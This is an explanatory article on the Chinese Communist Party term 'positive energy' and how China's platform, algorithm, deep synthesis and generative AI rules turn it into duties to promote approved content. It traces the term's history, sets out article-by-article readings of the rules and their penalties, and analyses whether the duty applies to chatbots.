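# The "positive energy" requirement in China's AI content rules

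## Where the term came from and what officials mean by it

"Positive energy" (正能量, *zhèng néngliàng*) is a Chinese Communist Party propaganda term for uplifting content, above all content that shows the Party and the government in a good light. Officials first applied it to television dramas and newspapers. Since 2020, China's internet regulator has also included it in rules requiring online platforms to promote approved content as well as remove forbidden content. Later rules extend that requirement to artificial intelligence.

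The phrase "positive energy" appears in the 2020 content ecosystem rules, which govern what platforms carry, and in the 2022 algorithm rules, which govern how feeds and rankings select content. It does not appear in the deep synthesis rules, which cover AI-generated and AI-altered media, or in the 2023 generative AI measures. Those texts use related phrases, chiefly "core socialist values" and "upward and toward good" (向上向善). The claim that the generative AI measures require chatbots to spread positive energy is therefore a paraphrase. Whether it is fair depends partly on how close these phrases are in official usage.

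### From self-help to slogan

The phrase comes from physics. In 2012 the British psychologist Richard Wiseman published a self-help book, *Rip It Up*, whose Chinese edition was titled *Positive Energy*. Wiseman applied the physics idea of competing energies to the human body and argued that people can become happier by changing their behavior, according to Triggs's *The Ideological Function of “Positive Energy” Discourse*, a study of the term in the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Around the same time, the phrase became popular on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Users would call a heart-warming film "full of positive energy", according to Quartz's *What do Chinese authorities want?* Before the 2012 Olympics, a grassroots movement of the same name praised the good conduct of ordinary people rather than medal-winners. The language magazine *Yaowen Jiaozi* then ranked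 "positive energy" as that year's top catchphrase.

In 2014, David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, a research group that tracks the Party's media vocabulary, tried to find out when the phrase became political. He searched several hundred Chinese newspapers for the full expression "transmitting positive energy to society" (传播社会正能量), because "positive energy" alone appears in too many unrelated contexts. He found no uses in the decade before July 2011, when three articles used it about concerts by Lo Ta-yu, a Taiwanese pop star. One of the articles claimed that Lo wanted to transmit positive energy to society through the shows. The expression next appeared in September 2012, in eight articles, and its use rose steadily from the last months of that year, as Xi Jinping took over the Party leadership. Bandurski thought Lo's tour might have inspired the propaganda officials, though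 this was impossible to confirm. Because the search missed every other wording, it is a better guide to when this slogan appeared than to when "positive energy" first became a political term.

Accounts differ on the term's first political use. In a later article for the China Media Project, Bandurski traced it to a forum in Beijing on 3 September 2012, where Wang Danyan, an official in the propaganda division of the state broadcasting regulator, praised the television drama *Beijing Youth* and others like it because they "transmit positive energy to society". Triggs found the term in *People's Daily* headlines from that August. Quartz cites a 2012 meeting at which Xi asked former US president Jimmy Carter for more positive energy in US-China relations. Another common account is that Xi introduced the phrase into politics at the 18th Party Congress.

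August 2012 is the best date for the phrase's arrival in the Party press, and September for its official adoption. The August headlines came first, but a newspaper can pick up a fashionable phrase without any policy behind it. At the September forum, Wang was an official describing what the state wanted producers to make, and the next day's *Beijing Business Today* ran his remark under a headline about the regulator encouraging dramas with positive energy. The congress is the weakest candidate because it met in November, after both the headlines and the forum. People who trace the phrase to the congress also say that Xi used it there to call for better relations with the United States. That sounds much like the Carter meeting, and they may have confused the two occasions. Quartz calls the Carter remark only "one of the first uses", so it need not conflict with an earlier date.

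Xi made the term part of national propaganda policy the following summer. At a conference on propaganda and ideological work on 19 and 20 August 2013, he told officials to "promote the main theme and spread positive energy" (弘扬主旋律,传播正能量), according to Gao (2016), a collection of Xi's remarks on the media. He applied the phrase to the arts at a forum on 15 October 2014. In his *Speech at the Forum on Literature and Art* (2014), he put "positive energy and infectiousness" first in a list of the qualities that make a work excellent, and complained about works that "excessively play up the dark side of society". At the forum he also praised a blogger, Zhou Xiaoping, for spreading positive energy. China Media Project's *Positive Energy*, a dictionary entry that many writers on the term rely on, misdates the forum to October 2013. The state news agency Xinhua printed the 2014 date on the official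 text, Xi's *在文艺工作座谈会上的讲话* (2015).

By then the phrase was common in the official press. Triggs counted 9,842 *People's Daily* articles that used it between 2012 and the end of 2016. Quartz reported in 2017 that the newspaper's use of the phrase had peaked in 2014 and had since moved into foreign affairs. Of the 111 articles that had used it so far that year, nearly 60 also contained the word "world".

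### What the phrase adds to older doctrine

The fullest definition from a senior official came from Lu Wei, who was Beijing's propaganda chief at the time of the September 2012 forum and later ran the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Speaking in London in September 2013, Lu said that positive energy "is meant to give people confidence and hope" and to encourage them to love their country, society and life. Lu also said the phrase had "acquired extra levels of meaning in China today". The definition sounds innocuous on its own, but the phrase's political meaning becomes clear when officials use it alongside three older ones, as they usually do.

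"Public opinion guidance" (舆论导向) is the doctrine that media must steer public opinion towards the Party's line. It dates from the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, after which Party leaders concluded that the press had helped lead the public astray. Under it, editors answer for the effect of what they publish as well as its accuracy. In February 2016 Xi said it covers entertainment, social news and advertising as much as political reporting, and new media as much as Party newspapers.

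Under Xi's predecessors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, the usual phrase for giving encouraging stories priority over discouraging ones was "emphasizing positive news", and Bandurski regards "positive energy" as closely related to it. Xi's 2013 formula joins "positive energy" to "singing the main theme" (唱响主旋律), which means keeping to the Party's line and policy. A local newspaper commentary, *弘扬主旋律 传播正能量* (Yan, 2013), soon explained that the main theme gives society's thinking a backbone and positive energy gives its development a source of power. Yan's examples of good propaganda were the history of the Party's struggle, the achievements of socialist construction and reform, and the deeds of model individuals. Yan thought the need for it was pressing because people's thinking had become more independent and varied while social conflicts accumulated. Yan also warned that propaganda produced only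 to complete a task is worthless and that the public will not accept it.

Guidance concerns the direction in which a story pushes its readers, the main theme concerns its politics, and positive energy concerns the feeling it leaves behind, which is supposed to favour the Party. In November 2014 Xie Jingshuai, propaganda chief of the city of Hanzhong, told journalists to grasp public opinion guidance correctly and, in the same speech, to "report beauty, spread beauty and transmit positive energy to society". Quartz found the opposite term, "negative energy", applied to any criticism of the government, which treats a complaint about policy as a fault in the complainer's attitude.

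"Positive energy" is also different from the "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观), which Chinese content rules cite far more often. Those are a fixed official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. On 24 February 2014 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, held a study session on them. Xi called promoting them a foundational project at that session, according to Nanchang Hangkong University's *学习资料* (2014), a set of study materials from the university's propaganda office. Three days later, at the first meeting of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, Xi asked for online propaganda that would promote the main theme, arouse positive energy and cultivate the core values. The core values are open to interpretation, but they are a list of things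 to believe in, and nobody has drawn up a comparable list for positive energy.

"Upward and toward good", the stock phrase of the AI rules, is even more closely related to "positive energy". In April 2016 Xi called for an online culture that is "positive and healthy, upward and toward good" and, later in the same sentence, for a cyberspace with abundant positive energy. Xi treated the two expressions as part of one programme, so a reader of the AI rules has good reason to connect them. But they are separate expressions, and the drafters of the rules could have used either.

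In *Positive energy*, Yang and Tang (2018) argue that the phrase, which came from a self-help book, served the Party well because of its "semantic versatility". They draw on the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who use "chain of equivalence" for the process by which different meanings or demands come to stand for one another under a shared label. A stranger's kindness, an athlete's persistence, love of country and confidence in the government can all count as positive energy, so someone who likes the everyday meaning has already accepted the vocabulary of the political one. Yang and Tang credit this versatility with the relative success of what they describe as a hegemonic intervention, an attempt by the state to regain influence it had lost to online speech. Bandurski similarly observes that the phrase sounds "more spiritual than ideological".

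Triggs's figures give the argument some support. Triggs sorted 540 *People's Daily* articles with the term in the headline by their main theme. The two most common themes in 2013 and 2014 were morality and reform, with international relations and media management also prominent. The moral sense therefore survived the Party's adoption of the phrase and appeared in the same newspaper as the political one. However, Triggs was the only coder and calls the study exploratory. The claim that the slogan works also depends on readers absorbing the political meaning along with the everyday one, and a count of headlines measures only what editors printed.

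### The "general requirement"

Policy documents on the internet now often repeat the formula "positive energy is the general requirement" (正能量是总要求). Its best-known source is Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo on 25 January 2019, at a study session on merging old and new media. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *支书参阅* (2019), a reading sheet for student Party branch secretaries, reprints the text. Xi said he had "said many times" that positive energy is the general requirement and that being able to keep control is the hard truth. He now added a third point, that using the internet well is the real skill.

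By Xi's account, then, only the last clause was new in 2019. The other two were in print by 15 September 2017, when a study group inside the CAC published an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal. In the translation introduced by Triolo and Webster (2017), *China’s Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, positive energy is "the overall requirement" and control is "the last word". It remains unclear on what occasion Xi first used these two clauses.

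The *Qiushi* essay shows more clearly than Xi's speech what the formula means in practice. Directly after the formula, the CAC group wrote that positive publicity online must grow "bigger and stronger" so that the Party's ideas are always the strongest voice in cyberspace. A few lines later, the group asked that the spirit of Xi's speeches "firmly occupy the first page and first headlines on Internet platforms". Here positive energy is about whose messages get the most visible places on a screen, and has little to do with cheerfulness. The platform rules later turned that concern into specific provisions.

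Xi also said in his 2019 speech that media organisations should explore using AI to gather, produce and distribute news, and should harness algorithms with "mainstream value orientation" (主流价值导向), meaning agreement with officially approved values. The phrase later became the rules' standard wording for feeds and rankings.

The demand has since widened to cover more of the people who make and distribute content. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the online ecosystem, reported in *健全网络生态治理长效机制 持续营造风清气正的网络空间* (2025) on the front page of People's Daily on 30 November. Xi called for stronger guidance of platforms, "self-media" (independent accounts, mostly run by individuals, on services such as WeChat and Douyin) and multi-channel networks (agencies that manage influencers). He wanted them to take on social responsibility and "consciously become spreaders of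 positive energy", in the translation of CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). In 2013 Xi had addressed propaganda officials, whose job this already was, whereas the 2025 instruction concerns businesses and private individuals. He named administrative permits among the means of making them comply. On AI, Xi said that new technologies both challenge and support online governance. CSET's editors read this as a sign that Xi regards AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

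### Who issues the rules

Although positive energy is a propaganda term, the CAC issued the rules that contain it, rather than the Central Propaganda Department, the Party body that directs propaganda, media and ideological work. The CAC issued the content ecosystem rules in its own name and the algorithm rules jointly with the market regulator and the ministries in charge of industry and public security, whose heads all signed Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) on 31 December 2021. The Department's name is not among the signatures.

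The Central Propaganda Department's role is easier to see one level up, in policy documents. On 17 September 2021, nine bodies signed guiding opinions on algorithms, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). The CAC signed first and the Department second, ahead of the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, public security, and culture and tourism, the market regulator and the broadcasting regulator. They addressed the document to provincial propaganda departments and provincial internet regulators. They also set out a standing arrangement for joint supervision, led by the CAC, in which the propaganda authorities take part.

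This text refers to positive energy throughout. The nine bodies began with Xi's three-part formula and set a goal of making algorithms "oriented properly with abundant positive energy" in about three years. They wanted positive energy to spread more accurately and effectively, and they wanted companies to use algorithms to strengthen it. In the same sentence they asked for algorithms to be guided "upward and for good", so the two phrases again appear together. They also set objectives for officials and asked them to speed up the drafting of binding regulations. The algorithm rules followed three and a half months later.

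In August 2021 the Department also joined other agencies in issuing guidelines on arts criticism that called for "comprehensive governance" of algorithmic recommendations, to stop "erroneous content" from spreading. Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021) noted that the effect on companies such as ByteDance and Weibo was unclear.

The CAC is involved in the Party's propaganda work as well as in regulating technology. It answers to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that began in 2014 as a leading group under Xi, and Lu Wei came to the CAC from a propaganda post. In the 2017 *Qiushi* essay, the CAC's study group described online public opinion as the most important task of propaganda and ideological work. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Feng (2022), for a radio report on the algorithm rules, that the rules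 could become "a pretty powerful lever to advance the general job of propaganda" in automated systems. Feng added that nobody yet knew how the authorities would measure whether an algorithm adhered to positive content.

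## How the platform rules made promotion a duty

The CAC issued its content ecosystem rules, *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), on 15 December 2019, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. The phrase "positive energy" appears twice in their 42 articles. Article 2 defines governance of online content as promoting positive energy and dealing with illegal and harmful information, and assigns it jointly to government, companies, society and internet users. Article 26 encourages industry associations to lead their members in "singing the main theme" and promoting positive energy. Neither article imposes obligations on platforms, which are set out in other articles that refer instead to three classes of content.

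### Three classes of content

| Class | Examples | Producers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged (Article 5) | Xi Jinping Thought, Party policy, economic achievements, core socialist values | Encouraged to publish it | Encouraged to show it in key positions |
| Illegal (Article 6) | Subversion, harm to national honour, slurs on heroes and martyrs, rumours that disrupt order, pornography | Must not publish it | Must not carry it |
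| Harmful (Article 7) | Clickbait, hyped scandals, improper comment on disasters, sexual innuendo, vulgarity | Must take measures to prevent and resist it | Must prevent and resist it, and keep it out of key positions |

Article 5 is the closest thing to an official list of what counts as positive energy online, and it lists kinds of content rather than beliefs. The link between Article 5 and positive energy comes from an unnamed CAC official, not from the text of the rules. The official said in December 2019 that the rules "clarify the concrete scope of positive energy information, illegal information and harmful information", according to Bandurski's article on the rules for China Media Project. Those three terms match Articles 5, 6 and 7.

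Article 5 lists seven kinds of positive content. The first two are Xi Jinping Thought and the Party's theories, policies and major decisions. The third is the highlights of economic and social development, and the fourth is the core socialist values and the nation's "uplifting" spirit. The fifth is content that answers public concerns and helps guide people to a consensus, and the sixth is content that raises the international influence of Chinese culture. The seventh is any other content that shows taste and responsibility, praises truth, goodness and beauty, or promotes unity and stability. Bandurski points out that officials under Jiang and Hu generally did not define positive propaganda. Article 5 does, and it applies to anyone who posts.

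In an article-by-article commentary on the rules, Wu Jinchao (2021), a Chinese graduate student at Nihon University in Tokyo, wrote that the sixth item on the list was closer to a slogan than a legal norm. Wu reasoned that individuals in China could use only domestic social networks, so they had little chance of influencing anyone abroad.

### From encouragement to requirement

Article 11 covers key positions (重点环节), the prominent places in an online service. It lists them for a dozen kinds of service, including the home screens of news and video apps, trending searches, pop-ups, the recommendation areas of shopping sites and word suggestions in typing software. A final item adds any other eye-catching position. The article's first paragraph encourages platforms to keep to a mainstream value orientation, improve their recommendation systems and actively show Article 5 content in these places.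 Its second paragraph forbids them to show Article 7 content there.

Article 12 is stricter. Under it, a platform that pushes content through personalised recommendation "shall" (应当) build a recommendation model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11. Article 10 requires platforms to block illegal content and resist harmful content. If "the requirements of Article 11" include that article's first paragraph, which encourages platforms to promote Article 5 content, then any app with a personalised feed has to promote it.

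Under Article 37, a platform that breaches Article 12 faces a summons from the internet regulator, a warning and an order to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, the regulator can make it stop updating its content. Article 36 sets the same measures for Article 11, but only for breaches of the second paragraph, which bans harmful content, so ignoring the encouragement carries no penalty of its own.

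Article 12 can reasonably be read as covering both the encouragement and the ban in Article 11, or only the ban. It cites the whole of Article 11, whereas Article 36 cites a single paragraph, which suggests the drafters meant to include both. The encouragement paragraph also mentions recommendation systems, which are the subject of Article 12. But an encouragement is not normally a requirement, so Article 12 may refer only to the ban. It would also be odd for the drafters to leave promotion out of Article 36 and then punish a failure to promote through Article 37.

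The wording slightly favours the stricter reading, but commentary on the rules does not settle the matter. Wu describes Article 11 as an encouragement, then skips Article 12 and turns to Article 15. Jufang Wang's chapter *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, in a volume edited by Chakravorti and Trachtman (2025), says in one place that the rules require platforms to distribute positive content and in another that the rules encourage them to. The legal portal China Justice Observer states that platforms "shall recommend" encouraged content to their users. That is true only for personalised feeds, and only if the stricter reading of Article 12 is right.

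Article 8 also says platforms "shall" foster an online culture that is "upward and toward good", the stock phrase of the later AI rules. The articles that set penalties for particular breaches don't mention this duty, but Article 40 makes any breach of the rules subject to whatever penalties other laws and administrative regulations provide.

The final version also dropped the fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan that the September 2019 draft had set for serious content violations, as Bandurski noticed. This changed little for illegal content, because Article 35 refers such cases to the Cybersecurity Law, which at the time allowed fines in the same range. For failures to promote content, the heaviest measure that Article 37 itself names is a suspension of updates. Under Article 39, regulators can restrict the online information services of platforms that seriously violate the rules or ban those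 platforms from the industry, but it is unclear from the article whether a failure to promote could count as a serious violation.

The CAC enforces the ban on harmful content in key positions. In one case it found that the news app Toutiao had let "harmful content" onto the main section of its trending list. It summoned the company, issued a warning and ordered it to fix the problem by a deadline, SpaceWar reported. Article 36 provides for these measures. The regulator did not say what the content was.

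### The algorithm rules

The algorithm rules, in force since 1 March 2022, omit the word "encourage" from the equivalent passages. Under Article 6, providers of algorithmic recommendation services "shall" uphold a mainstream value orientation, actively spread positive energy and promote the use of algorithms "upward and toward good". This makes spreading positive energy a direct duty for companies. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) translates the duty as "vigorously disseminate positive energy".

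Article 11 requires providers to actively show information that conforms to a mainstream value orientation in key positions, including home screens, trending searches, selected content, ranked lists and pop-ups. Providers must also set up ways for staff to intervene manually and for users to make their own choices. Article 17 lets users switch off personalised recommendations, but Article 11 also covers content that is not personalised, so approved material may still appear in a trending list even after users switch them off.

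Article 14 forbids providers from using algorithms to manipulate rankings or control trending searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Article 11 still requires a company to intervene in its lists to favour mainstream values, but the company may not do so to sway opinion for its own purposes.

The penalties for the two articles also differ. Article 31 covers ten provisions, including Article 14. Where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticise the company and order it to correct the breach. If it refuses or the case is serious, they suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 32 covers breaches of Articles 6 and 11, which regulators must handle under "relevant laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules" (rules issued by ministries and agencies such as the CAC).

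Article 32 does not show that the drafters thought promotion unimportant, because it also covers the provisions on children, elderly people, delivery workers, consumers and unfair competition, many of which deal with matters that other laws also cover. The second paragraph of Article 6 bans the spread of illegal information, which the Cybersecurity Law already punishes. It is harder to find another law that punishes a company for failing to spread positive energy.

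The most likely source of a penalty is the content ecosystem rules, which are a departmental rule. If Article 12 of those rules requires personalised feeds to promote Article 5 content, Article 37 provides for a summons, a warning and a possible suspension. If it does not, the duty to spread positive energy is formally binding but has no clear penalty.

Chinese commentators at the time took the duty seriously but didn't say how regulators would enforce it. Zheng Hao, an expert quoted by China Electronics News (2022), said that reforming the industry had to begin with correct values and that algorithms should be correctly oriented and full of positive energy, the wording used in the nine agencies' guiding opinions the previous September. Zheng also wanted algorithm safety assessments to cover ideological risks as well as risks to fairness and ethics.

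In March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China published *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary on the legal principles behind the rules. The problems it listed were security, algorithms that nobody can inspect, discrimination, and "information cocoons", in which a feed shows people only what they already like. It did not mention positive energy.

### A home screen with three clips

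Suppose a short-video app is considering three clips for its personalised home screen. One tells how a village escaped poverty through a government programme, one hypes a celebrity's affair, and one shows how to cook noodles. The home screen is a key position under Article 11 of the content ecosystem rules, which lists the home screens of video services.

The poverty story fits Article 5 as a highlight of economic and social development, and probably also as publicity for a central policy. The 2020 rules encourage the app to put the story on its home screen. Since 2022, the algorithm rules have required the app to show this kind of content there, but they don't require it to show this particular clip.

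The clip about the celebrity's affair falls under Article 7, which lists the hyping of gossip and scandal. Putting it on the home screen exposes the company to a summons and a warning under Article 36. A sober report on the same celebrity's conviction for tax evasion might be acceptable, because Article 7 is about hype. The clip is not banned outright elsewhere in the app, but the company must try to keep such material out and deal with it when found. The company also may not tag a viewer as interested in celebrity scandals, because Article 10 of the algorithm rules forbids using keywords from harmful information as interest tags, and Article 31 allows a fine for doing so.

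The noodle clip belongs to none of the three classes, so the app may show it freely. Neither set of rules specifies what share of a screen approved content should fill. The regulator decides whether a home screen with one poverty story and forty cooking clips satisfies the duty to show approved content "actively".

If the company leaves out the poverty story and everything like it, it breaches Article 11 of the algorithm rules, but any penalty has to come from somewhere else. Showing the affair clip carries a definite penalty. On paper, then, the company risks more by showing such clips than by leaving out such stories.

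### Did the rules ban negative posts?

When the content ecosystem rules took effect, Business Insider (2020) reported that a "sweeping new law" banned people from posting any negative content online. VICE's *China Just Outlawed Clickbait and Sensationalist Headlines* said the rules made it unacceptable to post content "seen as negative". Both relied on an unofficial translation by Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who runs the website China Law Translate. Daum called the class of content in Article 7 "negative".

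Article 7 covers content described as 不良 (bad or unhealthy), which Bandurski translates as "harmful" and Hao (2024), in *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, as "adverse". It lists things like misleading headlines, gore and regional discrimination, but does not mention pessimism or criticism of the government. Producers are to "prevent and resist" the listed content, which is weaker than the "must not" of Article 6. Article 5 only encourages people to post positive material, so together the three articles do not impose a total ban on negative content.

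The reporters had grounds for concern. Article 7 covers "improper" comment on natural disasters and major accidents, which mattered in the first months of the coronavirus outbreak, and ends with any other content that harms the online ecosystem. Article 6 bans rumours that disrupt economic or social order. An official who wanted to suppress bad news could use any of these provisions. The rules also cover ordinary users. Article 18 bars them from posting illegal content and requires them to resist harmful content, and Article 38 lets regulators punish them under other laws.

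A later CAC notice, issued in December 2023, came closer to what the press had described by targeting "negative and pessimistic" (消极厌世) content in short videos. China Media Project's *Policing Pessimism and Everything Else* (2023) describes that phrase as impossible to define precisely. Even this notice targeted a mood on video platforms and did not ban every negative post.

### Vague rules and cautious platforms

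Daum called the new conditions "distressingly vague and easily abused". Lenz, in *China’s good netizens*, a comment piece for the German think tank MERICS, argued that the vagueness is useful to the authorities. People who cannot tell what is allowed become over-cautious, watch one another and censor themselves, so officials seldom need to go to court. Lenz called this a "soft law approach" to desirable content, with older, harsher laws held in reserve for undesirable content.

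There is some evidence of that caution from the days when the rules took effect. One blogger who shared gay-themed comics deleted recent posts and stopped sharing for a few days, according to South China Morning Post's *China tightens controls on internet* (2020). Another, who wrote about responsibility for the epidemic, feared losing the account. These are two people at a tense moment who were afraid of the bans, so their cases provide little evidence about the effect of the duty to promote.

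In *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* (2020), Kong Xiangwen, an administrative lawyer in Beijing, explains more fully why companies remove too much content. The paper is about Chinese internet law in general rather than these rules. Regulations from 2000 required platforms to act only on "obviously" illegal content, but nearly all later laws dropped that word. Regulators also tend to punish platforms for hosting illegal content, whether or not the company was at fault. The author of a risky post gets most of the benefit while the platform bears the legal risk, so the company's safest course is to delete the post. In one of Kong's examples, a platform removed the national weather service's "yellow" typhoon warning because "yellow" is also slang for pornography. Kong wanted to restore the "obviously illegal" test.

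The same reasoning probably applies to promotion, although Kong does not discuss it. A company that cannot tell how much positive energy is enough has reason to choose material no official could object to, and official media are the safest source. The weak penalties for failing to promote reduce this incentive. But companies depend on the same regulator for their licences, and Wang notes that they seldom appeal its decisions.

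Tong Zhiwei, a constitutional lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that the CAC had set abstract standards for speech without giving citizens a remedy in court, and that only the national legislature could limit a constitutional right in this way.

The CAC said it aimed to create a good online ecosystem, protect citizens' rights and safeguard national security and the public interest. Its official claimed that the rules clarify what counts as positive, illegal and harmful content. This is partly fair, because the rules' lists are more specific than earlier slogans. But all three lists end in a catch-all, and those for positive and harmful content are especially open-ended.

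The argument for promoting good content as well as removing bad content is that it changes what people see in the first place. Xi told the Politburo in November 2025 that if the source is clear, the stream will be clear, so positive voices and mainstream values should shape cyberspace, according to the People's Daily report. Some legal scholars defend a similar idea on liberal grounds. In *从内容监管到生态调控*, a study of online abuse, Zhu Xiaoyan (2024) warns that pressing platforms to police ever more posts suppresses speech and raises their costs. Zhu would rather have platforms improve the conditions in which people post, partly by encouraging good content. That case is strongest when "good" means civil or well made, but Article 5's list of content to encourage begins with Xi Jinping Thought.

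## How the duty reaches AI-generated content

The platform rules mostly concern services that choose among other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own text. The deep synthesis rules and the generative AI measures cover chatbots most directly, but neither contains the phrase "positive energy". A duty to spread it could still apply to AI output indirectly, through the algorithm rules or the 2020 content ecosystem rules, though both routes rest on interpretations of the text that are not settled law.

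### What the AI rules require

The CAC issued the deep synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), with the ministries of industry and public security. The rules cover services that use algorithms to produce or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. Their list of technologies includes question-and-answer dialogue, so they apply to chatbots as well as face-swapping apps. Under Article 4, providers "shall" keep to the correct political direction, public opinion guidance and value orientation, and promote deep synthesis services that go "upward and toward good".

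Article 4 is binding and uses the Party's propaganda vocabulary, but it concerns the service as a whole and doesn't require any particular output to be uplifting. The more detailed duties aim to keep bad material out. Article 10 requires providers to review user inputs and system outputs and to keep a library of features for recognising illegal and harmful information, but the rules don't require an equivalent library of material to promote.

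The CAC and six other bodies issued the generative AI measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, in 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company or university uses only internally. Article 4 requires anyone providing or using such a service to "adhere to core socialist values". The same sentence bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, damages the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or false and harmful. Article 5 comes closest to mentioning "positive energy". It encourages, but does not require, using generative AI to produce good-quality content that is "positive and healthy, upward and toward good".

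However, "adhere" (坚持) is an active verb, so an official could argue that a model that avoids every banned topic but never says anything positive about the country is failing to adhere to patriotism, one of the twelve values. The drafting history makes that reading less likely.

### From "embody" to "adhere"

The CAC's draft of April 2023 went further, stating, "Content generated using generative AI shall embody the Core Socialist Values" (translation quoted in Zhang, 2023, *China's New AI Regulations*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk). Read literally, this would have applied even to content unrelated to politics, such as a recipe.

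The law firm Han Kun compared the draft and final measures in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). The drafters replaced "embody" (体现) with "adhere to" and removed generated content as the subject of the sentence, so the duty now falls on the service's providers and users. They dropped a ban on content that might disrupt the economic or social order, and changed a requirement that output be true and accurate into a duty to take steps to improve accuracy. They also added the encouragement of positive content in Article 5.

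An optional request for positive content replaced the demand that all output express official values. Practical concerns may explain the change. Zhang reported that many Chinese lawyers seemed to doubt that regulators could enforce the draft as written, and no developer can guarantee what a language model will write.

### The route through the algorithm rules

The best argument that AI companies must spread positive energy starts with Article 2 of the algorithm rules. Article 2 defines algorithmic recommendation as providing information to users using certain kinds of algorithm, and names five: generation and synthesis, personalised push, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and scheduling and decision-making. This definition seems to include a chatbot's answer, though few people would call that a "recommendation".

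The deep synthesis rules strengthen the argument that the algorithm rules cover chatbots. They define deep synthesis as technology that uses "generation and synthesis algorithms" (生成合成类算法), the same term that appears in the algorithm rules. A chatbot uses such an algorithm to provide information to users, so its operator is a provider of algorithmic recommendation services. Article 6 of the algorithm rules requires those providers to spread positive energy.

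Other parts of the text fit this reading. Article 13 of the algorithm rules forbids news services to generate fake news, so the drafters were thinking about making content as well as distributing it. Only laws and administrative regulations can override Article 2. The later AI rules are departmental rules, which rank lower, so they don't displace it. Three Han Kun lawyers, Duan, Xu and Wang (2022), similarly wrote in *虚拟数字人系列之六* that the algorithm rules and the content ecosystem rules already regulated generation and synthesis algorithms in general terms.

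The filing system is more ambiguous evidence. Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules and Article 17 of the generative AI measures both require providers to file their algorithms under the algorithm rules if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning they could shape opinion or move people to act. This puts chatbots and feeds under the same filing system. But if chatbots already counted as recommendation services, they would have had to file without these articles. The drafters may also have mentioned only filing because they did not want the other duties in the algorithm rules to apply.

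The wording of Article 19 slightly favours the broader view. It requires providers to file "in accordance with" (按照) the algorithm rules, and companies that only supply the technology to file "by reference to" (参照) that requirement. Chinese drafters normally use "by reference to" to extend a rule to someone it does not directly cover, which implies that the algorithm rules do cover the providers.

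Lawyers advising companies tend to describe the rules more narrowly. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, another Han Kun overview, include generation and synthesis among the algorithms covered, but describe the rules as applying to companies that "push" information to users in feeds, short video, search and online shopping. The main duties they list are filing and safety assessment, fair pricing, an off switch for personalisation, and protections for children and elderly people. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the algorithm rules' filing and transparency obligations still apply to operators of companion chatbots, which supports the view that the rules cover chatbots for more than filing. Neither publication mentions positive energy. Client briefings concentrate on what regulators are likely to enforce, so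 these omissions are better evidence about the practical risk than about whether the duty exists.

The duty's wording covers generative services, but what it would require of them is much less clear. The word "spread" (传播) suits a service that distributes material to many people better than one that answers a single person's question. The rules' most concrete instruction on promotion is to show approved information in key positions, and a chat window has few such positions.

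### The route through content producers

Article 9 of the generative AI measures makes providers bear "the responsibility of a producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者). The April draft had made them responsible as producers of the content their product generates. The final wording uses the exact term that the 2020 content ecosystem rules apply to people and organisations that make, copy or post content. Article 5 of those rules encourages these producers to publish approved material. The shared term makes it reasonable to read the two texts together.

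An AI company that takes on a producer's responsibilities must follow the restrictions on illegal and harmful content, but it is encouraged rather than required to promote positive energy. Article 9 does not give it a platform's duties over recommendation models and key positions, although a company that also runs a feed has those duties anyway.

Technical guidance makes the connection in the same limited way. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, a set of basic safety requirements for generative AI. It defines "illegal and harmful information" by reference to the 11 illegal and nine harmful classes in the content ecosystem rules, but does not draw on their list of encouraged content.

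### Penalties

Article 21 of the generative AI measures requires regulators to penalise breaches under existing legislation, including the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The April draft would also have allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a permanent shutdown, but the final version dropped both.

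These fallback penalties apply to any breach of the generative AI measures, including a failure to "adhere to core socialist values". The algorithm rules have no equivalent penalty for failing to spread positive energy. An official who disliked a chatbot's tone would therefore find it easier to act under the generative AI measures, even though "core socialist values" is a vaguer phrase than "positive energy".

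### What the safety standard tests

A national standard, GB/T 45654, gives the most detailed guidance on what these rules mean in practice. It is available in English as State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it. The "T" means that the standard is recommended and not compulsory in itself, but according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Under its forerunner, the 2024 TC260 document, providers had to assess themselves against the requirements and submit the report when they filed.

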